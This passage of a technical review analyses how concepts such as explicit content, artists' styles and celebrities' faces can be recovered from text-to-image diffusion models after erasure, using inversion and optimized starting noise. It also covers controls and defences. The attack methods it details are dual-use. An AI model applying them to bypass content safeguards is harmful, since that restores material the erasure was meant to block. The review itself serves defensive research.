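The ratio also doesn't separate memory from general ability, because it should be near 1 both for a model with intact knowledge of parachutes and for one that can encode any photograph. The paper's definition of memory includes anything the model can generate through generalization, so its conclusion is compatible with the model assembling the image.

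Rusanovsky and colleagues knew that inversion might be too powerful a test. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result through a model with churches erased. The reconstruction was poor, and the recovered noise was about 7 standard deviations from typical random noise, compared with about 2 for the intact picture. Inversion therefore doesn't work equally well on every image. But a shuffled picture is unlike any photograph, so a realistic picture of an object absent from the model's training data would be a better comparison.

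### Inversion through an untrained network

The first version of *TINA+*, called TINA, described a successful reconstruction as "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. TINA inverts a picture with an empty prompt, which keeps edits to the text pathway from interfering. At each step, it adjusts the latent until the latent satisfies the exact DDIM equation, which removes most of the error in ordinary inversion.

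The later paper, *TINA+*, tested this claim by running the same procedures on a denoiser with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so every recognized image was a false positive. For each concept, the table gives the share of 50 reconstructed pictures that a classifier recognized.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift's face |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
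| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, starting from a slightly noisy picture | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

A simple calculation suggests how an untrained network could do this. If its noise predictions are close to zero, a DDIM step only rescales the latent:

$$x_{t-1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;x_t$$

Inversion then scales the encoded picture's values down to about 7% and returns the result as the "starting noise". Sampling scales them back up, and the trained decoder recovers the original picture. The measurements in *TINA+* fit this account, because the latents from the random network had far too small a norm.

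TINA+ therefore penalizes any latent whose squared length is more than 10 standard deviations below the expected value. At the end of the inversion, lengths down to about 121 avoid the penalty, compared with 128 for typical noise. With the penalty, none of the 50 reconstructions from the random network passed for either concept, so the false-positive rate is unlikely to be above about 6%. The penalty depends only on length, so it can miss latents with unusual patterns.

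Erased models still reconstructed the pictures under the same penalty. The identity detector recognized Taylor Swift in 96% of images from an ESD model and 94% from a STEREO model. These reconstructions evidently depend on something the networks learned in training. The control can't show whether that was Swift's face or faces in general, because a random network has learned neither.

TINA+ recovered parachutes in 80% to 94% of cases across eight erasure methods, while UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates on the same models ranged from 6% to 100%. TINA+'s rates could be this uniform because every method left the knowledge intact, or because the models can reproduce almost any realistic picture.

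The tench results are even harder to interpret. TINA+ succeeded on 72% of pictures with SalUn and 80% with AdvUnlearn, whereas IVO succeeded on 2% of prompts with each. IVO may have failed to recover knowledge that remained in the model, or TINA+ may have reconstructed the fish without that knowledge.

*TINA+* also looks for traces of the concepts inside the erased networks. On a t-SNE map, the optimized noises for four concepts are mixed together, but the activations they produce form a separate cluster for each concept. The paper treats this as consistent with the concepts' representations surviving erasure. But each concept's noises went through a different ESD model, the one with that concept erased, so the clusters could partly reflect differences between the four networks. Running all the noises through one model would remove this problem.

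### Why random seeds give stronger evidence

Random starting noise contains no information about parachutes. If an erased model generates a parachute from a random seed, without a classifier gradient or reference picture, the information must have come from the prompt and the model's weights, including those of the text encoder that interprets the prompt.

Choosing the best of N images adds at most log₂ N bits of information, or about 12 bits for 4,000 images. An optimized noise array stored at 16 bits per number can hold 262,144 bits, or about 33 kilobytes, which is enough for a compressed photograph. A gradient search won't use all of that capacity, but inversion through an untrained network shows that starting noise can carry a recognizable picture.

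In the studies by Komaei Koma and colleagues, people labeled only images from random seeds, not images from optimized noise, so there is also better evidence that the detector is right about the random-seed images.

Re-emergence under random seeds is also limited evidence. When it is rare, it may be due to classifier errors. A real parachute shows that the model can still generate some parachutes, but not that its ability is intact. If no parachute appears, the model may have lost the knowledge, or ordinary noise may not elicit it. An optimized search is most useful in this case, but this is also where it most needs a control.

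### The never-trained control

The decisive control is to run the same search on a model that never learned the concept. A researcher would train one generator on a full set of images and a second on the same set without parachutes, then erase parachutes from the first. The optimizer, the number of steps, the prompts, the starting noises and the classifier would be the same for both. The three explanations predict different results:

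| Explanation | Success on the never-trained model | Success on the erased model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact knowledge | Low | High for every erasure method |
| Avoidance or removal | Low | High after avoidance, low after removal |
| Assembly | High | About the same as on the never-trained model |

Mixed results are likely, and a simple ratio would describe them. If s is the success rate on each model, then

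$$R = \frac{s_{\text{erased}}-s_{\text{never-trained}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{never-trained}}}$$

R is near 1 if the erased model behaves like the original and near 0 if it behaves like a model that never learned the concept. If the erased, never-trained and original models succeeded 60%, 40% and 90% of the time, R would be 0.4. With 200 independent starts per model, the 20-point difference between the erased and never-trained models would have a standard error of about 5 points. If the never-trained model succeeded almost as often as the original, the search would be unsuitable for measuring what erasure left behind.

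For IVO, the original model should still guide both searches. This keeps the outside information equal, so any difference in success comes from the model under attack. Shi and colleagues' experiment shows why a weaker control isn't enough. Their chosen directions restored cats in 76% of images from a UCE model, while random directions with matched values restored none. This shows that not just any disturbance of similar strength would work. But the chosen directions came from the original model, and they accept that the erased model may have built the concept from the information they supplied. Applying the same directions to a never-trained model would test this.

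Training the second model is the main obstacle. Retraining a full-size generator is very expensive, and filtering the data may not be enough, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced explicit images after its training data was filtered. A small generator trained on labeled photographs would be much cheaper, and people could check the filtering more thoroughly. They would have to remove parachutes in the background of other pictures and decide whether paragliders count. Several training runs of each model would show how much the results vary by chance.

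An easier version of this control needs no new generator. A researcher could invent an object, render realistic pictures of it, and train a classifier to recognize it. No existing generator can have learned the object, so optimizing Stable Diffusion's starting noise with that classifier would measure how often a search can produce something the model never learned. Inverting the rendered pictures would provide the same check for *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* and *TINA+*. The invented object should be about as complex as a parachute, since a simple coloured shape would be easier to produce and would make the evidence from erased models look weaker than it is.

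## Training experiments: using difficult noise to strengthen erasure

A starting noise that brings back an erased concept can also serve as a training example. Random noise wastes many erasure updates on images that don't show the concept, so Komaei Koma and colleagues tried two ways of focusing training on noise that still produces it. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* scores batches of random noise and trains on the worst cases. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* uses a gradient search to make the noise more difficult.

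### Weighting random noise by concept score

Adaptive Noise Sampling, the method in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, keeps the loss of an existing erasure method such as ESD and changes only the noises used in training. One update for parachutes goes as follows:

1. Draw 20 starting noises and generate an image from each with the current model.
2. Use a fixed classifier to give each image a concept score a between 0 and 1.
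3. Divide each score by the batch average to get a weight.
4. Keep the four images with the highest weights, add noise to their latents at random levels, and compute the erasure loss for each.
5. Multiply each loss by its weight and take one gradient step.

Training treats the weights as constants, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the sampler. It starts from the original model, so at first most images show a parachute and the weights are fairly even. Later the weights can differ sharply. For example, if one image scores 0.9, three score 0.1 and the other sixteen score 0, the average is 0.06. The clear parachute then gets a weight of 15, and the three doubtful images get 1.67 each.

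This weighting comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using draws from another. Let A(z) be the concept score of the image made from z, and let Z be the average of A over random noise. The distribution that concentrates on difficult noise is

$$U(z) = \mathcal N(z;0,I)\,\frac{A(z)}{Z}$$

Nobody can sample from U directly, but the average erasure loss under it can be rewritten as an average over ordinary noise:

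$$\int U(z)\,\ell(z)\,dz = \int \mathcal N(z;0,I)\,\frac{A(z)}{Z}\,\ell(z)\,dz = \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\Big[\frac{A(z)}{Z}\,\ell(z)\Big]$$

Each random draw therefore needs the weight A(z)/Z. Z is unknown, so the batch average ā replaces it. As the erasure succeeds, the scores and their average both approach zero, and the weight approaches 0/0. To prevent this, Komaei Koma and colleagues add a small constant γ, set to 0.0001:

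$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\bar a + \gamma}$$

If all 20 scores are 0.000001, each weight is about 0.01 instead of 1, and the update is almost zero. At higher scores the constant has little effect. Suppose 2% of draws still show a parachute, and the classifier gives every other image a score of 0.001. About two-thirds of batches then contain no parachute, and every weight in them is about 0.91. With the true Z, those weights would be about 0.05. Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that an error in the average changes the update's size but not its direction. This is right within one batch, but the error also makes batches without parachutes count too much in training overall.

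### Results with weighted random noise

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same 4,000 random-seed images per model as the earlier comparison of explicit-content failures. NudeNet guided the training and OpenNSFW2 evaluated the results. Annotators also labeled 2,000 images per model.

| Erasure method | Failures, standard | Failures, adaptive | Re-emergence rate, standard | Re-emergence rate, adaptive | Marked explicit by people, standard | Marked explicit by people, adaptive |
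|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 | 201 | 7% | 2% | 24.0% | 2.8% |
| ACE | 491 | 60 | 4% | 0.5% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| EAP | 1,142 | 638 | 25% | 10% | 37.0% | 18.6% |
| RECELER | 693 | 326 | 12% | 6% | 33.0% | 21.8% |

All four methods improved on every measure, but the size of the improvement depended on whether the detector or people judged the images. For RECELER, the detector found 53% fewer failures, while people marked 34% fewer images as explicit.

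Another experiment makes it less clear how much the weighting itself contributes. Komaei Koma and colleagues added noise to the images before NudeNet scored them, enough to lower its confidence from 0.77 to 0.25 in a separate check. Training still achieved 51% to 71% of the original reduction in failures. Perhaps a rough ranking of the images is enough. Part of the gain could also come from other changes to the training, such as its length, since ACE took 500 steps instead of 2,000. Running the new schedule with equal weights would separate these explanations.

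Training ACE took 7 hours 20 minutes, up from 4 hours 40 minutes, despite the smaller number of steps, because each step also has to generate and score 20 images. A version that needs less compute draws four noises and trains on the worst one, and it still reduced ACE's failures to 119.

Training with difficult noise also reduced failures on newer generators, by 25% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 30% on FLUX.1. Prompt attacks succeeded less often too, although the training had changed only the choice of noise. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 76.4% to 23.3%.

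For objects, adaptive training slightly weakened erasure. The classifier found parachutes in 1.6% of images from EAP (up from 0%), 1.4% from RECELER (up from 0.4%) and 1.2% from ACE (up from 0%). Only ESD improved, from 0.4% to 0.1%. On average over ten objects, each erased separately, the models became better at generating the other nine, with RECELER's accuracy on them rising from 72.5% to 79.9%. This trade-off is plausible when random noise almost never produces the erased object, because the scores then provide little signal for training.

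EAP's reported average success at removing ten painting styles rose from 95.2% to 99.3%, and the models also kept more of the other styles. But the gains on those other styles are strangely regular. EAP's accuracy on the remaining styles rose by exactly 2.12 percentage points for nine of the ten erased styles, and ESD's by exactly 2.51 points for the same nine. Gains from separate training runs would normally vary, so these results should be checked against the raw data before anyone relies on them.

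### Training on optimized noise

Random draws can only supply difficult noise that is fairly common. Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore used ReNO to search for it during the training of one-step models. At training step k, the procedure picks a prompt naming the concept, draws a random z and optimizes it against the current weights θ_k. It then makes one ordinary erasure update with the best noise found:

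$$z_k \approx \arg\max_z\,\big[R(G_{\theta_k}(\text{prompt},z)) + K(z)\big], \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - s\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(\theta_k;\text{prompt},z_k)$$

R is ReNO's combined reward, K is ReNO's term that keeps the noise at a typical length, s is the step size, and L is the loss of the chosen erasure method, including its term for preserving other content. The search restarts after each update because noise that was difficult for the old weights may be easy for the new ones.

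Standard adversarial training uses one loss, which the attacker tries to raise and the model is trained to lower. Here the attack and the training have different objectives, since ReNO's reward doesn't measure the erased concept directly.

The next table compares explicit-content failures in 4,000 images from SD-Turbo. "Best of N" means drawing 4, 8 or 16 random noises and training on the highest-scoring one. Its column gives the best result from those three settings. Adaptive Noise Sampling drew eight noises here and trained on two.

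| Erasure method | Standard | Best of N | Adaptive Noise Sampling | Optimized noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 374 | 552 | 671 | 308 |
| EAP | 297 | 364 | 478 | 168 |
| RECELER | 675 | 576 | 516 | 65 |
| ESD | 800 | 581 | 412 | 343 |
| ACE | 559 | 515 | 628 | 206 |

Optimized noise gave the fewest failures in every row. Adaptive Noise Sampling did worse than standard training for AGE, EAP and ACE, so its success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 carried over only partly. Shorter training is a likely reason for AGE and EAP, where adaptive training took 500 steps and standard training took 2,000. ACE took 2,000 steps in both cases, so training length can't explain its result.

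Training length also affects the best-of-N comparison. AGE and EAP were trained for only 200 steps with best-of-N noise but 500 with optimized noise. The evidence for the gradient search is stronger for RECELER, ESD and ACE, where best-of-N training ran for more steps than training with optimized noise and still left more failures. However, the two searches didn't use equal computing time. A 50-step gradient search takes about as long as generating 150 random images, and the largest random pool had 16.

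Results could also vary widely between training runs. With best-of-N noise, AGE had 552 failures for N = 4, 1,310 for N = 8 and 783 for N = 16. A larger pool should contain more difficult noise, so this rise and fall probably reflects chance differences in training. These swings are much larger than AGE's improvement from 374 to 308, but not much larger than RECELER's drop from 675 to 65.

Human annotators also found fewer explicit images after training on optimized noise. Out of 2,000 images per model, the number marked explicit fell from 362 to 23 for RECELER, from 385 to 195 for ESD, from 275 to 117 for ACE and from 141 to 94 for EAP. For AGE, it fell only from 167 to 149, which could easily be chance. On SDXL-Turbo, detected failures fell by between 12% (AGE) and 80% (RECELER).

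Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest that training for fewer steps can easily make up for the time spent on the searches. That is doubtful if each search takes 50 gradient steps of 0.55 seconds. AGE's 500 searches would then take 3.8 hours and eliminate 1,500 ordinary updates, so training would be faster overall only if each of those updates took more than 9 seconds.

### Styles, objects and the average improvement of 32.66%

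In the style-erasure experiments on SD-Turbo, Komaei Koma and colleagues gave both versions of each method the same number of updates. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognized the named style, averaged over ten erased styles. The original model scored 87.1%.

| Erasure method | Erased style, standard | Erased style, optimized noise | Other styles, standard | Other styles, optimized noise |
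|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 31.8% | 24.8% | 65.4% | 64.3% |
| EAP | 31.8% | 31.4% | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| RECELER | 19.2% | 6.4% | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| ESD | 26.1% | 21.4% | 58.7% | 64.9% |
| ACE | 31.1% | 20.4% | 81.9% | 82.4% |

RECELER erased styles best but damaged other styles most, and training on optimized noise made that damage worse. With ESD, this training improved both erasure and the preservation of other styles. The averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. With RECELER, recognition of the erased style fell from 79% to 23% for Monet but rose from 1% to 20% for Picasso. There was little room for improvement on Van Gogh's style, because standard training had already reduced its recognition to 3% or less with every method.

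The paper's headline result is an average relative improvement of 32.66%. It is the mean of three other averages:

$$\frac{54.35\% + 28.48\% + 15.14\%}{3} = 32.66\%$$

These are the average reductions for explicit content, styles and objects. The object figure has little meaning, because standard erasure had already reduced recognition of the erased object to between 0.02% and 0.40%. With 500 images for each of ten objects, the five methods together produced 25,000 images per condition. The classifier recognized the erased object in 65 images after standard erasure and in 51 after training on optimized noise. EAP's count fell from 19 to 10, which accounts for nine of the total drop of 14 and enters the average as a 47% improvement. RECELER's count stayed at one and enters as 0%.

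Without objects, the average would be 41.4%, so the headline figure understates the benefit where there was room for improvement. Either average leaves out the variation between methods, from 1% for EAP on styles to 90% for RECELER on explicit content. For explicit content, the total number of failures is a clearer measure, and it fell from 2,705 to 1,090 across the five methods.

### Repeating the search on the new models

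Komaei Koma and colleagues also ran ReNO against the models trained on optimized noise, using the same 20 prompts and 10 seeds. After the search, the mean detector score was 0.05 for RECELER, 0.13 for EAP, 0.16 for ACE, 0.23 for AGE and 0.26 for ESD. The standard models' final scores had ranged from 0.23 to 0.61. The search still raised every model's score, including ESD's from 0.08 to 0.26. Given these means, up to 52% of ESD's images could exceed the detector's 0.5 cut-off, compared with at most 10% of RECELER's.

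This test used the same kind of search as the training, and a model can learn to resist one search while remaining vulnerable to another. For instance, its gradients may become less useful without the concept becoming harder to reach. ReNO moved the noise about as far on four of the new models as on the standard ones, which is some evidence that the gradients had not vanished. But ReNO's gradients also reflect general image quality, so they may no longer have led towards the concept. A search guided by a concept detector would be a stronger test. So would IVO, which neither study tried, because it usually starts from a picture of the concept and may reach noise that ReNO never encounters.

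No one appears to have trained a multi-step model on optimized noise. Adaptive Noise Sampling works on such models, but it draws all its noise at random. Direct Noise Optimization took three minutes per search on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At that rate, a 300-step training run with one search per step would need about 15 hours of searching, roughly twice as long as the whole adaptive training run for ACE. The experiment is therefore practical on one GPU.

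Neither approach guarantees that the concept is erased for every starting noise. Adaptive training of ACE draws 20 noises at each of 500 steps, or 10,000 in total. If one noise in 100,000 still produced the concept, there would be about a 90% chance that training never sampled such a noise. Gradient searches can reach rarer noise, but they start from random points and can stop at local peaks. Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge this limit for training on optimized noise.

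### Other erasure methods tested with chosen noise

Some erasure methods have been tested against difficult noise without being trained on it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* presents the attack IVO and the erasure method CeFlune. CeFlune records the activity of each linear layer during sampling, once with a prompt naming the concept and once with an empty prompt. It then fine-tunes only the layers whose activity in the two runs is not significantly correlated. Its training latents come from unrelated pictures with random noise added. Averaged over IVO and four other attacks, the attack success rate was lower against CeFlune than against any other erasure method compared. That average can hide a weakness to one of the attacks, and the same team designed IVO and CeFlune, so an independent noise search would be a useful check.

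Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, train on pairs of pictures. One picture shows the concept, such as a scene in Van Gogh's style, and the other shows the same scene without it. Let x_t be the noisy latent of the first picture and x_ref the clean latent of the second. The denoiser learns to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

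Subtracting this noise from x_t leaves the picture without the concept. The model learns the same target with the original prompt and with an empty one. Xiang and colleagues tested the model against the inversion attack from *TINA+*, which also uses an empty prompt. The attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 0% of pictures and Taylor Swift's face in 6%, compared with 46% and 94% for STEREO.

The empty-prompt training accounts for nearly all of this resistance. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time after training with the original prompt alone, and 2% of the time after training with the empty prompt alone. The result shows that a model can resist inversion and still generate good images, but not that the training removed the style from the model. The model may have learned to detect partly finished Van Gogh pictures and steer generation away from them. The paper doesn't test an attack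 that searches for noise that works with an ordinary prompt.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tested its erasure method with the noise-based probe of Lu and colleagues, which adds random noise during sampling. The probe recovered the erased concept in 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.1% for STEREO. However, the new method kept 81.1% accuracy on unrelated concepts, while STEREO kept about 52%.

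A defence can also strengthen erasure while the model generates an image. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) inverted pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals through erased models, then generated images from the recovered noise with an empty prompt. The erased concept returned in 92.9% of images for ESD, 94.4% for RECELER and 94.9% for UCE. Their defence, IRECE, uses cross-attention early in sampling to find the part of the latent representing the concept, and replaces it with fresh random noise. This reduced the rates to 35.1%, 42.2% and 54.4%. Because IRECE overwrites some of what the starting noise contributed, it might also weaken noise found by gradient search, but Weng and colleagues tested only inverted noise. IRECE can protect a hosted service, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can skip it.
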